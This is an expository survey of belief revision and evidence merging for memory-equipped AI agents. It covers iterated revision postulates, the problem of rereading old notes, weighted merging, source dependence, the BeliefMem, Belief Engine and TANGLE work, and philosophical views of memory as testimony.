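| C1 | If q implies p, then B(E ∗ p ∗ q) = B(E ∗ q) | An earlier report makes no difference if a later one implies it. | The p-states keep their order among themselves. |
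| C2 | If q implies ¬p, then B(E ∗ p ∗ q) = B(E ∗ q) | An earlier report makes no difference if a later one contradicts it. | The ¬p-states keep their order among themselves. |
| C3 | If p ∈ B(E ∗ q), then p ∈ B(E ∗ p ∗ q) | If the agent would believe p after learning only q, it also does so after learning p and then q. | A p-state that is more plausible than a ¬p-state stays more plausible. |
| C4 | If ¬p ∉ B(E ∗ q), then ¬p ∉ B(E ∗ p ∗ q) | If learning only q would not make the agent reject p, learning p and then q doesn't either. | A p-state that is at least as plausible as a ¬p-state stays so. |
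| Independence | If ¬p ∉ B(E ∗ q), then p ∈ B(E ∗ p ∗ q) | If learning only q would not make the agent reject p, then after learning p and then q it believes p. | A p-state that is at least as plausible as a ¬p-state becomes strictly more plausible. |

For an operation that obeys AGM, each postulate is equivalent to the condition in its last column.

Darwiche and Pearl's own example shows why Independence is needed. Someone sees an animal that looks like a bird and, as it comes closer, sees that it is red. An expert then examines it and concludes that it isn't a bird. The observer should surely still believe that it is red, but C1 to C4 allow them to drop that belief. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, explain that when the observer saw the colour, they should also have come to believe that the animal is red even if it isn't a bird. Independence guarantees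 this conditional belief, and it implies both C3 and C4.

### Three ways to reorder the same states

The postulates still leave a choice of operators:

- Natural revision, usually credited to Craig Boutilier, moves the most plausible p-states to the top and leaves the order of all other states unchanged.
- Lexicographic revision, due to Abhaya Nayak, puts every p-state above every ¬p-state and keeps the old order within each group.
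- Restrained revision, which Booth and Meyer (2011) introduce in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, works like natural revision except that it also breaks ties between p-states and ¬p-states in favour of the p-states.

Suppose the agent believes that the database is on the new server (n) and has no opinion on whether last night's backup succeeded (b). It then reads in a log that the backup succeeded. The table lists each state's rank before and after the agent revises by b, where 0 is the most plausible.

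| State | Before | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n, b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| n, not b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| not n, b | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| not n, not b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

All three versions of the agent now believe n and b. If the monitoring tool then reports ¬n, natural revision leaves the agent with no opinion about the backup, because the two ¬n-states are still tied, as in the red bird example. With the other two operators, the agent still believes that the backup succeeded.

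Now suppose that instead of the tool's report, the agent learns that backups always fail on the new server, so n and b can't both be true. Under lexicographic revision it keeps b, the newer belief, and concludes that the database isn't on the new server. Under restrained revision it keeps n and concludes that the backup failed.

Examples in the literature support both answers. In Booth and Meyer's example, a visitor to a wildlife park sees a distant creature that is clearly red. A local says that if it's red, it's a bird. The creature comes closer and is plainly not a bird. Under lexicographic revision, the visitor concludes that the creature isn't red after all, which is absurd. Under restrained revision, the visitor rejects the local's remark instead. In Darwiche and Pearl's example, a detective believes that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder, then receives persuasive evidence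 against John and, later, against Mary. Darwiche and Pearl think the detective should conclude that both did it, as lexicographic revision requires. Under restrained revision, the detective concludes that John is innocent.

Restrained revision can also undo a correction, which looks bad for an agent that receives them. Suppose the agent has no opinion about the database and believes that the backup succeeded. It hears that the database has moved, then that it hasn't, and finally learns that the backup failed. Under restrained revision, it again believes that the database has moved, although the news about the backup was unrelated. Booth and Meyer prove the general result that a surprise after two contradictory reports cancels the second and restores the first. Lexicographic revision preserves the correction.

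### A note that bundles two facts

All three operators satisfy C2, which many logicians reject because of how it treats compound statements. Suppose the agent has no opinion on p or q and reads a note that states "p and q". It then learns that p is false. Since ¬p contradicts "p and q", C2 requires the agent's beliefs to be the same as if it had never read the note. The agent therefore loses its belief in q, even though ¬p doesn't contradict q.

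*Parallel Belief Revision* (Delgrande and Jin, 2012) describes someone who hears that Alice and Bob both went to a party and later learns that Alice didn't go. Under C2, that person no longer believes that Bob went. In the paper's larger example, an agent takes in a trillion facts as one conjunction, and when one of them turns out to be false, it stops believing all the others.

C2 has defenders, and its condition on the ordering seems as natural as the one for C1. Learning that p is true doesn't seem to give the agent a reason to change how it ranks the states where p is false. Jin and Thielscher also show that C2 is the only one of the four original postulates that rules out "amnesic" revision, where an agent forgets everything except the new input whenever there is a conflict. But this is a weaker reason to keep C2 if the agent satisfies Independence, which also rules out amnesic revision,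 since an amnesic agent would forget that the animal is red.

A better defence is that if one person vouched for both p and q, and p turns out to be false, the agent may have good reason to stop relying on that person for q as well. Delgrande and Jin accept this for some cases, so they let the agent revise either by the single statement "p and q" or by the set of statements {p, q}. The agent comes to believe both p and q either way. After revising by the set, however, its most plausible ¬p-states are ones where q is true, so it still believes q if it later learns that p is false.

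The way an agent divides up its notes therefore matters. An agent that writes "The database is on the new server and payroll runs on the old one" as a single entry should treat it as two items unless an error in one half is a reason to doubt the other. A trust partition for the source could help the agent decide whether to split the entry.

C2 also conflicts with an axiom due to Rohit Parikh, which requires that if an agent's beliefs divide into two parts with no vocabulary in common, a revision that concerns only one part leaves the other unchanged. Parikh's axiom makes the agent keep q where C2 makes it lose q, so no operator can satisfy both. Aravanis and colleagues (2019), in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, found that Independence is inconsistent with Parikh's axiom too. They also conclude that an ordering of possible states isn't enough to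 represent a belief state.

### What happens when the agent rereads an old note

The preference for the latest input causes a more basic problem for an agent with a store. Suppose its software treats each note it retrieves as a new input:

1. On Monday the colleague reports n. The agent revises by n and writes a note, "The database is on the new server."
2. On Thursday an administrator checks and reports ¬n. By Success, the agent now believes ¬n.
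3. On Friday the agent retrieves Monday's note and revises by n again.
4. By Success, n ∈ B(E ∗ n ∗ ¬n ∗ n). The agent believes that the database is on the new server.
5. Since n contradicts ¬n, C2 gives B(E ∗ n ∗ ¬n ∗ n) = B(E ∗ n ∗ n), and by C1 this equals B(E ∗ n).

On Friday the agent has the same beliefs it had on Monday, as though the administrator had never reported anything. Success alone restores the old belief, and C2 also removes whatever else the agent had concluded from the correction. Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision all give this result because they satisfy Success, C1 and C2.

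An agent that writes down a correction can still end up believing the old note. If it retrieves both notes, it believes whichever it reads second, and that order may depend only on how the search engine sorts its results. Adding more corrections doesn't help as long as the old note stays in the store and the agent can still read it last.

It is a mistake to treat Friday's reading of the note as a new report about the database, because nobody looked at the servers that day. If the agent keeps the note in its original place in the sequence, before the administrator's report, it can reread the note repeatedly and still believe ¬n. To do this, the note needs a date, and the agent must order reports by date, not by when they enter its prompt. But dates solve the problem only if later reports should override earlier ones.

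### Why the order of arrival might not matter

Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, argue that there is no reason to prefer recent reports when the world isn't changing. If three friends each leave a message on an answering machine describing the same party, the order of the messages is irrelevant. Historians may even prefer older reports of an ancient event, since the people who wrote them were closer to it.

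In this approach, the agent ranks reports by reliability and merges them. When no two reports have the same rank, the agent can simply start with the most reliable report and work down the list, accepting each one that is consistent with those already accepted. Its prior beliefs go on the list too, with their own ranks. Ordinary repeated revision is the special case in which reports are ranked by recency.

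In the wildlife park example, the visitor's own observations that the creature is red and isn't a bird rank above a stranger's generalisation, so the visitor rejects the generalisation. In the murder case, the answer depends on whether the detective has better grounds for thinking that only one person was involved or for suspecting John. Booth and Meyer suggest choosing an operator to suit the context, but in these two examples the relevant context seems to be the quality of each piece of evidence.

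One of Delgrande and colleagues' postulates is that a less reliable report can never make the agent give up something it accepts on the basis of more reliable ones. This also solves the rereading problem, because Monday's note keeps the colleague's rank whenever the agent reads it. If the administrator ranks higher, the note can't bring back n on Friday. If the colleague ranks higher, the agent should have kept believing n on Thursday.

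If later reports are treated as more reliable, the postulates for merging imply C1, C3, C4 and Independence, but not C2. When each report has its own rank, adding C2 rules out every method except the simple one just described. That method accepts or rejects "p and q" as a whole, whereas some other methods can keep q if p and q are separate items at the same rank.

It is also unclear what a plausibility ordering represents. Delgrande and colleagues point out that on one reading it contains general background knowledge, such as how often database migrations fail. A report about one server is then no reason to change the ordering, and postulates about how to change it are hardly relevant. Those postulates make sense if the ordering sums up evidence about the particular case, but then it is hard to see why the latest evidence should always override the rest.

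Under Singleton and Booth's Rearrangement postulate, the order of the reports makes no difference to what the agent believes. This is incompatible with applying Success to every source. Suppose A reports p and B reports ¬p about the same case. Under Success, the agent believes whichever report comes last. Under Rearrangement, it must hold the same beliefs in either order, so it would have to believe both p and ¬p. Singleton and Booth avoid the contradiction because only their completely reliable source is sure to be believed.

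Rereading can still do harm when the order of reports doesn't matter, because the agent may count the same report twice. This happens with Singleton and Booth's operator that adds up penalties.

### The same question with probabilities

Whether order matters for an agent that uses probabilities depends on how it represents what it has learned. Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, covers evidence that changes the probability of a statement E without making E certain. If the new probability of E is x, then the new probability of any other statement H is

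P′(H) = x · P(H | E) + (1 − x) · P(H | ¬E)

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the database is on the new server. It treats the colleague's message as an instruction to set this probability to 0.7, and the tool's report as one to set it to 0.2. Whichever comes second overwrites the probability set by the first.

The agent can instead give each report a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if its content is true divided by its probability if its content is false. Say the colleague's message is 7/3 times as probable if the database has moved, and the tool's report is 4 times as probable if it hasn't. The agent multiplies the odds of n by 7/3 for the message and divides them by 4 for the tool's report. If the odds start even, either report alone has the same effect as before, but together they give odds of 7 to 12 in either order.

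| Order of reports | Setting fixed probabilities | Multiplying by likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, then tool | 0.50 → 0.70 → 0.20 | 0.50 → 0.70 → 0.37 |
| Tool, then colleague | 0.50 → 0.20 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.20 → 0.37 |

Order can matter even when the two reports are about different statements. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013) shows that plausibility rankings also have this problem when inputs fix how firmly the agent believes two statements that depend on each other. Wagner (2022), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, thinks that the order dependence of Jeffrey's rule has caused much unjustified concern. He argues that when an agent learns the same thing on two occasions, its odds change by the same factor each time, though the resulting probability can differ. If each report is represented by that factor, the order of learning doesn't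 matter.

That seems right, but the agent still has to determine the factors. Weisberg argues in *Commutativity or Holism?* that neither Jeffrey's rule nor ordinary conditioning can satisfy both order independence and the view that what an experience supports always depends on background assumptions. Suppose the agent learns that the monitoring tool often displays outdated records. If it learns this before the tool's next reading, it will give that reading a ratio close to 1. If it learns this afterwards, it will already have divided its odds by 4. To reach the same conclusion in the second case, it has to reweigh the reading, so it needs to have kept the reading and not just the resulting probability.

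### Was the old report wrong, or is it out of date?

The discussion so far has assumed that the database stays in one place. If the database can move, the agent needs to know whether it is correcting a mistake, which calls for revision, or recording a change, which calls for updating.

Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed a separate rule for updating. An agent that revises by p looks at all the p-states and picks the most plausible. An agent that updates by p takes each state it currently considers possible, finds the p-states closest to that state, and keeps them all. In the earlier example, when the agent learns that someone has put a book on the table, the "book only" state stays as it is and the "magazine only" state becomes "book and magazine". The agent has to allow for both, so it can't rule out a magazine.

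Katsuno and Mendelzon also proposed attaching times to statements, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls useful. The agent would then believe "n on Monday" and "not n on Thursday", which conflict only if it also believes that the database didn't change in between. That third belief is now explicit, and the agent can give it up instead of either report.

In both cases the agent should now believe that the database is on the old server, but its other conclusions should differ. If the colleague was wrong on Monday, the agent has some reason to doubt the colleague's other messages, and anything it did on Tuesday because of the note was a mistake. If someone moved the database back on Wednesday, the agent has no new reason to doubt the colleague, and the note is still true of Monday. An agent that overwrites the note with the tool's report can no longer distinguish these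 cases.

Recency is a good guide when the fact is likely to have changed since the earlier report. Suppose the colleague's message on Monday made it 90% probable that the database was on the new server, and the tool's report on Thursday is 4 times as probable if the database is on the old server as if it is on the new one. If there is a 1% chance that the database switched servers in between, in either direction, the agent should still think on Thursday that the database is 67% likely to be on the new server. With the same reports but a 40% chance of a switch, as there might be for a service that the company moves often, the figure falls to 26%.

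A later report also deserves more weight if its source has seen the earlier one and explains what was wrong with it. An administrator who writes "I saw Monday's message, but the migration failed halfway" has taken the colleague's evidence into account.

A report's recency depends on the time it describes, which can be well before the time it arrives. The monitoring tool's report reached the agent on Thursday, but if the tool was displaying a record from the previous week, the colleague's message is the more recent evidence.

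## Combining conflicting reports from sources of unequal reliability

Suppose two colleagues tell the agent that the database and the payroll system have both moved to the new server, while the monitoring tool reports that neither has. All three reports describe the same afternoon, so the agent can't use recency to choose between them. Merging by priority would let the most reliable source win no matter how many others disagreed. If several weaker sources should be able to outweigh a stronger one, the agent needs a way to determine how many it takes.

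### Merging under constraints

Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, review the standard logical theory, which treats all sources as equally reliable. A merging operator Δ takes a collection R of reports, one from each source, and a constraint μ that the result has to satisfy. The agent can put anything it is certain of into μ. The operator returns Δμ(R), the agent's merged view, and should obey nine postulates:

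| Postulate | In words |
|---|---|
| IC0 | The result satisfies the constraint. |
| IC1 | The result is consistent if the constraint is. |
| IC2 | If the reports and the constraint are all consistent together, the agent accepts all of them. |
| IC3 | Logically equivalent reports and constraints give equivalent results. |
| IC4 | When there are only two sources, and both reports satisfy the constraint, the result can't be compatible with one report and incompatible with the other. |
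| IC5 and IC6 | If the results for two groups of sources have some states in common, merging the groups gives exactly those states. |
| IC7 and IC8 | If a stricter constraint still allows some of the chosen states, the agent keeps exactly those. |

With a single source, merging reduces to AGM revision, with the constraint μ as the new input. The Success postulate therefore holds only for μ, and no source is guaranteed to be believed.

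The nine postulates do not determine how to settle a conflict. The two main policies are majority and arbitration. A majority operator also satisfies the postulate Maj, under which a group's view prevails if enough copies of its reports are added to the collection. An arbitration operator instead tries to keep the result from straying too far from any source's view. Its extra postulate, Arb, favours middle positions. If one source ranks state x as more plausible than y, another ranks x as more plausible than z, and their combined ranking places y and z level, then the combined ranking must place x above both.

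### A case where majority and arbitration disagree

Most of the well-behaved operators measure distances. For each state that the constraint allows, the agent counts how many basic facts it would have to change to reach the nearest state that fits each source's report. It then combines each state's counts into one score and keeps the states with the best score.

Adding up each state's counts gives a majority operator. Gmax, an arbitration operator, sorts each state's counts from largest to smallest and compares states by their largest count, using the next largest to break ties. The table shows the results of applying both operators to the server reports without any constraint.

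| State | Colleague 1 | Colleague 2 | Tool | Sum | Sorted for Gmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both services have moved | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Only the database has moved | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Only payroll has moved | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Neither has moved | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2, 2, 0 |

The sum gives the colleagues' answer, that both services have moved. Gmax gives the answer that exactly one has moved, but not which one. If the agent knows that the two services always share a server and adds this as a constraint, only the top and bottom rows remain, and both operators give the top one.

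No source reported that exactly one service had moved. Compromises like this make more sense when the sources are people with different wishes. In Konieczny and Pino Pérez's example, four co-owners of a block of flats disagree about building a pool, a tennis court and a car park, and building two or more will raise the rent. The sum operator's result is to build all three and raise the rent. Gmax's result is to build either the tennis court or the car park and leave the rent unchanged, which seems a reasonable compromise between the owners. But an agent trying to find out where payroll runs has no such reason to compromise between its colleagues' reports and a monitoring tool's. Konieczny and Pino Pérez note that the same postulates suit beliefs and goals equally well, and that one way to distinguish merging beliefs from merging goals is to ask whether the method finds the truth.

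### Giving the sources weights

Liberatore (2022), in *Belief merging in absence of reliability information*, describes the oldest way to handle unequal reliability, which is to multiply each source's distances by a weight before adding them:

score(state) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₘdₘ

If the tool has a weight of 3 and each colleague a weight of 1, the scores in the table become 6, 5, 5 and 4. The agent now concludes that neither service has moved. If the tool's weight is 2, all four states tie. Under the sum, giving the tool a weight of 3 has the same effect as adding two more tools that agree with it.

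*Weighted Merging of Propositional Belief Bases* (Everaere, Fellah and colleagues, 2023) extends the postulates to weighted sources. If the agent already accepts a source's report, raising that source's weight can't make the agent drop it. The agent will also accept any report that is consistent with the constraint if its source has a large enough weight.

However, IC2 carries over unchanged, so the agent accepts reports that don't conflict, whatever their weights. It therefore accepts an unopposed claim from a stranger, just as it does in credibility-limited revision. The weights measure only how reliable sources are relative to one another, not whether a source is worth believing at all.

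It is also unclear where the weights should come from. If sources rate their own statements, a "7" from one must mean the same as a "7" from another. Konieczny and Pino Pérez find this assumption plausible for identical sensors but unrealistic for sources that reason for themselves.

Nor can an agent that knows nothing about its sources simply give them equal weights. In an example of Liberatore's, two sources rate how unlikely three scenarios are:

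| Scenario | Source 1 | Source 2 | Equal weights | Source 1 weighted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With equal weights, the agent settles on B. If it then learns that source 1 is twice as reliable, it can no longer choose between B and C. Learning more about the sources has made the agent less certain, which suggests that its original confidence in B was unjustified. To avoid this, Liberatore considers every possible set of weights and accepts only what holds under all of them. This approach is very cautious. In the server example, it leaves the agent with no opinion about either service, because all four states tie when the tool's weight equals that of the two colleagues combined.

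### What a weight means in terms of probability

Likelihood ratios give the weights a meaning. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a source gives the right one with probability r, whichever answer that is. Its report is then r/(1 − r) times as probable if the report is true as if it is false. This likelihood ratio is 9 for a source that is right 90% of the time and 1.5 for one that is right 60% of the time.

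Say one source with a reliability of 0.9 reports that the database is on the old server, and several sources with a reliability of 0.6 report that it is on the new one. If the odds start even and the sources are independent, the agent multiplies the ratios on each side:

| Sources reporting "new" | Their combined ratio | Odds of old to new | Probability of "old" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 | 9 to 7.6 | 54% |
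| 6 | 1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4 | 9 to 11.4 | 44% |

So the better source outweighs five of the others but not six.

Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so the natural weight for a source of reliability r is ln(r/(1 − r)). This is about 2.20 for a reliability of 0.9 and 0.41 for 0.6, so one source of the first kind counts as much as about 5.4 of the second. These weights justify the sum operator. If each source reports on every fact, makes errors on different facts independently, and all states are equally probable beforehand, the most probable state is the one with the lowest weighted sum of distances. In the server example, if each colleague is right about a given fact 60% of the time, the tool needs to be right only about 70% of the time to overrule them both. Gmax has no comparable justification, since it ranks a state that implies one error by each of three sources above a state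 that implies two errors by a single source.

Condorcet's jury theorem is an old argument for majorities along the same lines. If independent people answer a yes-or-no question and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is wrong falls towards zero as the group grows. When each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. Konieczny and Pino Pérez call the theorem's assumptions very restrictive, partly because they don't allow for undecided people.

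### When six sources are really one

Sources are independent here if, given the true answer, an error by one does not make an error by another more likely. Independent sources can still agree often, because they respond to the same facts.

Suppose that the six people who said "new server" had all read one post in the company chat and repeated it. Their six messages carry only the post's evidence, a ratio of 1.5. The odds are then 9 to 1.5, and the probability that the database is on the old server rises from 44% to 86%. The same would be true if the six had never spoken but had all looked at one outdated diagram. But someone who checks the server before repeating the post adds evidence.

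An agent usually won't know whether its sources copied each other, but even a slight suspicion matters a lot. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that all six repeated one post, and otherwise treats them as independent. The probability that all six report "new" is then

- 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.052 if the database is on the new server, and
- 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.0081 if it is on the old one.

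The combined ratio falls from 11.4 to about 6.5, so the single better source wins again, at 58%. With a 10% chance of copying, the ratio is only 2.3.

The effect is so large because six mediocre sources rarely all agree unless they are copying. Independent sources would be unanimous about 5% of the time, while copying sources always are. If an agent initially assigns a 10% probability to copying, the agreement alone raises it to 69%. Unanimity among weak sources is therefore partly evidence that they aren't independent. The agent's own notes can add more copies.

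A majority operator cannot prevent this, because Maj requires that a view prevail if it is repeated often enough. In the server example, Gmax gives the same compromise however many copies of the tool's report arrive, but it would also ignore any number of independent confirmations.

### Uninformative sources and misleading ones

A source with a likelihood ratio of 1 is equally likely to make a report whether the report is true or false, so the agent should not change its beliefs in response. With two possible answers, such a source is right half the time.

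A ratio below 1 means the report is evidence against its own content. If a source is right only 30% of the time on a yes-or-no question, its ratio is 3/7. When it reports that the database has moved, an agent that thought this 50% likely should now think it 30% likely. Such a source is more useful than a coin toss, as long as it keeps being wrong at the same rate. Someone lying on purpose might change their error rate once they notice that the agent believes the opposite of what they say. Weighted merging can't represent such a source, because its weights must be positive.

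Being wrong most of the time doesn't always make a source misleading, however. Suppose there are k possible answers and the source spreads its errors evenly over the wrong ones. If the answer it names is true, it names it with probability r. If some other answer is true, it names this one with probability (1 − r)/(k − 1). The likelihood ratio between the two is

r(k − 1)/(1 − r)

which equals 1 exactly when r = 1/k. With ten possible servers, a source is uninformative if it is right 10% of the time. One that is right 30% of the time has a ratio of about 3.9, although it is usually wrong. If two such sources independently name the same server, the probability that they are right rises from 10% to 62%.

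That figure assumes the errors are evenly spread. Suppose the monitoring tool's only fault is that it misses 70% of moves and keeps showing the old server. That reading is then only 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 times as probable if the database is still there as if it has moved. If the tool shows any other server, the agent can be certain the database is there, because this fault only produces readings of the old server. A single reliability score for the tool would not distinguish between these two kinds of reading.

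### BeliefMem and the Belief Engine

Two systems from 2026 give language-model agents explicit rules for combining evidence. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, present BeliefMem, which stores several candidate conclusions about a matter, each with its own number between 0 and 1. If calls to an online service keep timing out, for example, it can store both "the service has failed" and "the service is limiting our requests". When a new observation supports a candidate with number p, BeliefMem updates it by a noisy-OR rule:

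p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − e), 0.99)

Here e is the strength of the new evidence. The rule treats each observation as having an independent chance e of establishing the conclusion, so the conclusion fails only if every observation fails. Three observations of strength 0.6 raise a candidate from 0.7 to 0.88, then 0.95, then 0.98. Six copies of one post would raise it as much as six separate checks would. Every supporting observation raises the number unless its strength is 0. If a strength of 0.5 meant "right half the time", a coin toss would raise a candidate from 0.7 to 0.85.

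When an observation supports a rival candidate, the system cuts the existing candidate's number to 0.25 and archives the previous value. New candidates enter at between 0.7 and 0.9. In the server example, six reports of "new" would bring that candidate to the 0.99 ceiling, and a single report of "old" would then drop it to 0.25 and put "old" on top. If the "old" report came first, "new" would end up on top. With two rival candidates, the one supported by the latest observation always ends up with the higher number, so Success returns in a milder form, in which the agent still sees both candidates.

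Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text, and LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. They also removed parts of the system to see what mattered:

| Version | ALFWorld tasks completed | LoCoMo score (word overlap with the right answer, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9% | 42.4 |
| All candidates kept, numbers hidden from the agent | 51.8% | 28.5 |
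| Only the likeliest candidate kept | 28.7% | 22.6 |

On ALFWorld, most of the benefit came from keeping the alternatives, even without numbers attached to them. The numbers mattered more on LoCoMo. Liao and colleagues also planted 102 wrong conclusions in the memory, then supplied a random mixture of valid and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of these conclusions as a memory that stored one conclusion at a time. None of these tests varied how trustworthy the sources were or whether they had copied each other. A language model estimates the strength of the evidence, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is not a calibrated probability.

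The Belief Engine, which Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, built for simulated debates, works with log-odds. It breaks each message into arguments for or against a proposition and gives each one a strength s between 0 and 1. The log-odds of the proposition are then

L = Σ ± ln(1 + s·g)

with a plus for arguments in favour and a minus for those against. The factor g is a setting called anchoring for the agent's initial arguments and another called uptake for later ones. Each argument thus multiplies the odds by 1 + s·g, and adding the logarithms treats the arguments as independent.

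With settings of at most 1, as in the experiments, an argument can at most double the odds. The strengths measure how good an argument is, not how reliable its source is, and the system has no separate setting for trust in a speaker. If the reliabilities 0.9 and 0.6 were used as strengths anyway, with an uptake of 1, the factors would be 1.9 and 1.6 instead of 9 and 1.5, and two weak sources would be enough to outweigh the strong one.

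Unlike BeliefMem, the Belief Engine guards against repetition by counting only the stronger of two arguments on the same side when their wording is similar enough. In a controlled test, repeating a claim three or five times left the agent's position unchanged. This makes sense in a debate, where a repeated argument adds nothing, but it works less well for observations, because similar wording doesn't show whether reports came from the same source. Six people who each check the server will probably all write "it's on the new server", and the system would count their reports as one. It could also count a single rumour six times if the rumour were paraphrased in six very different ways.

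To compare the rule with human behaviour, Yang and colleagues replayed online discussions involving 2,495 people and tried to reconstruct their final opinions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the Belief Engine's typical error was 0.466, compared with 0.489 for assuming that nobody changed their mind. The improvement was much larger for people who had moved in the direction of the evidence, but identifying those people requires knowing their final opinions. These results concern how people respond to arguments, so they don't show that the rule leads to true beliefs.

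### Conflicts that evidence cannot settle

When the evidence leaves the question open, the agent's action should depend on how bad a mistake would be. At 54%, it should lean towards the old server. But suppose switching off a server still in use would be 50 times as bad as leaving an unused one running for another day. The agent should then switch it off only if it is at least 98% sure that nobody needs it. Until then, it is better to ask someone or run a check.

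*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents behave in such cases. Its benchmark, TANGLE, contains 541 conflicts in the stored memories of 40 invented people, written so that the memories alone can't settle them. In 193 cases, a preference depends on a context that the user's request leaves out. In 121, the user's habits keep changing back and forth. In the remaining 227, sources contradict each other and it is unclear which has authority. For instance, a user preparing an insurance claim finds that the written policy conflicts with an exception someone promised verbally.

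When a preference depends on context, two memories of it can differ without contradicting each other, since each is true in its own setting. No choice of weights will help, and an average of the two preferences might suit neither setting. The agent needs to find out which context applies, just as it may need the dates of two conflicting reports.

Five language models answered the requests given all the relevant memories, and two other models graded the answers out of 20. Even the best model averaged below 15. All five scored higher on detecting a conflict than on acting on it, and lowest on asking for the missing information. Because no case in the benchmark has a recoverable answer, it can't show whether a model that hedges well would also commit to an answer when the evidence is good enough.

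Fixed rules were a poor remedy. Always trusting the latest memory, the majority or a preferred type of source gives a definite answer even when none is justified. In 28% of the context-dependent cases, the majority vote was exactly tied. Yang and colleagues propose that the model choose an action before it writes its answer: commit, give a conditional answer, ask the user, verify, defer, or suggest a trial that is easy to reverse. It should pick the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and be more careful when a mistake would be serious. All three models tested with this method matched their confidence to the evidence better, but one improved little overall because its answers covered less of the relevant detail.

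The agent can choose well only if its store still holds both sides of the conflict. When the researchers had four memory systems build their stores from conversations, Letta preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. If the store contains the written policy but has lost the verbal exception, the agent has no reason to ask about the exception.

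## The agent's own past note as a source

An agent that retrieves the note "The database is on the new server" may not know whether the note was based on an administrator's check, a colleague's tentative remark or a guess from an earlier session. How much the agent should rely on the note depends on what the note is evidence of. Philosophers have long debated nearly the same question about human memory.

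### The case for treating a note as testimony

On one view, a note is testimony from an earlier self, and the agent should weigh it like a report from anyone else. The argument goes like this:

1. What an agent ought to believe at a given time depends only on what it has to go on at that time.
2. In the second session, the agent has the note but not the message that led to it.
3. So the message can affect what the agent ought to believe now only by way of the note.
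4. The fact that the agent wrote the note itself doesn't, on its own, make the note more likely to be true.
5. So the agent should give the note as much weight as the same sentence from any other writer who was equally reliable and equally well informed.

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden defends general versions of premises 1 and 4, which he calls Synchronicity and Impartiality. One of his arguments uses a science-fiction case in which a machine in New York scans a woman's body, destroys it, and creates an exact copy of her in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. Hedden points out that nobody has to settle this to work out what the copies ought to believe, because that depends on their evidence.

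The case is less exotic for language-model agents, because two sessions can run at once from one memory store, and a company can switch models between when a note is written and when it is read. On the testimony view, the reader only needs to know how reliable the writer was and doesn't have to decide whether they are "the same agent".

One worry about this view is that if no rule links today's beliefs to yesterday's, an agent may change its mind all the time. Hedden imagines a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. His preferred answer is that a body of evidence supports only one rational state of belief, so a rational physicist wouldn't switch without new evidence. Many philosophers reject that claim, and if they are right, an agent may need some additional reason to stand by its earlier conclusions.

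### The case for preservation

The rival view is that memory carries a belief forward together with whatever support it originally had. Its best-known defence is by Burge (1993), in *Content Preservation*, who starts from long chains of reasoning such as mathematical proofs:

1. Reasoning takes time, and by the last step a reasoner is often no longer thinking about the support for the first.
2. The conclusion can still be well supported.
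3. If a remembered step were only evidence about the reasoner's earlier thoughts, the conclusion would depend on an extra premise, that the reasoner's memory is reliable.
4. A mathematical proof contains no such premise.
5. So memory makes the earlier steps available along with their support, without being part of that support.

Calling a note "testimony" doesn't rule this view out, because Burge says something similar about testimony. *Is Memory Preservation?* describes him as treating memory and testimony as conduits for something that the person, or someone else, verified earlier. Longworth's *Preserving Reasons* (2021) also defends the idea that a speaker can pass on reasons along with a belief.

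Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, separates three positions that are easy to run together:

| Theory | What evidence an apparent memory of p provides | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | That one's memory reports p | A reason to think one's memory is reliable |
| Direct | That one's memory reports p | Nothing, unless there is reason for doubt |
| Transmission | p itself | That one knew p when one stored it |

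Weatherson accepts the transmission theory for memory but rejects it for testimony. The theory's condition, that there was earlier knowledge to transmit, is a serious obstacle for an agent with notes. On Monday the agent didn't know that the database had moved, since it had only a colleague's "I think". When the agent later reads the bare note, it can't tell that it lacked this knowledge on Monday.

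### Forgotten reasons and forgotten doubts

People often keep a belief after they forget why they formed it. Senor (2007), in *Preserving Preservationism*, gives the example of his belief that Abraham Lincoln was killed in Ford's Theater. He must have learned this from a teacher or a book, but he no longer remembers which. The belief still seems justified, but it is hard to explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* calls this the problem of forgotten evidence and lists Gilbert Harman's 1986 work among its sources.

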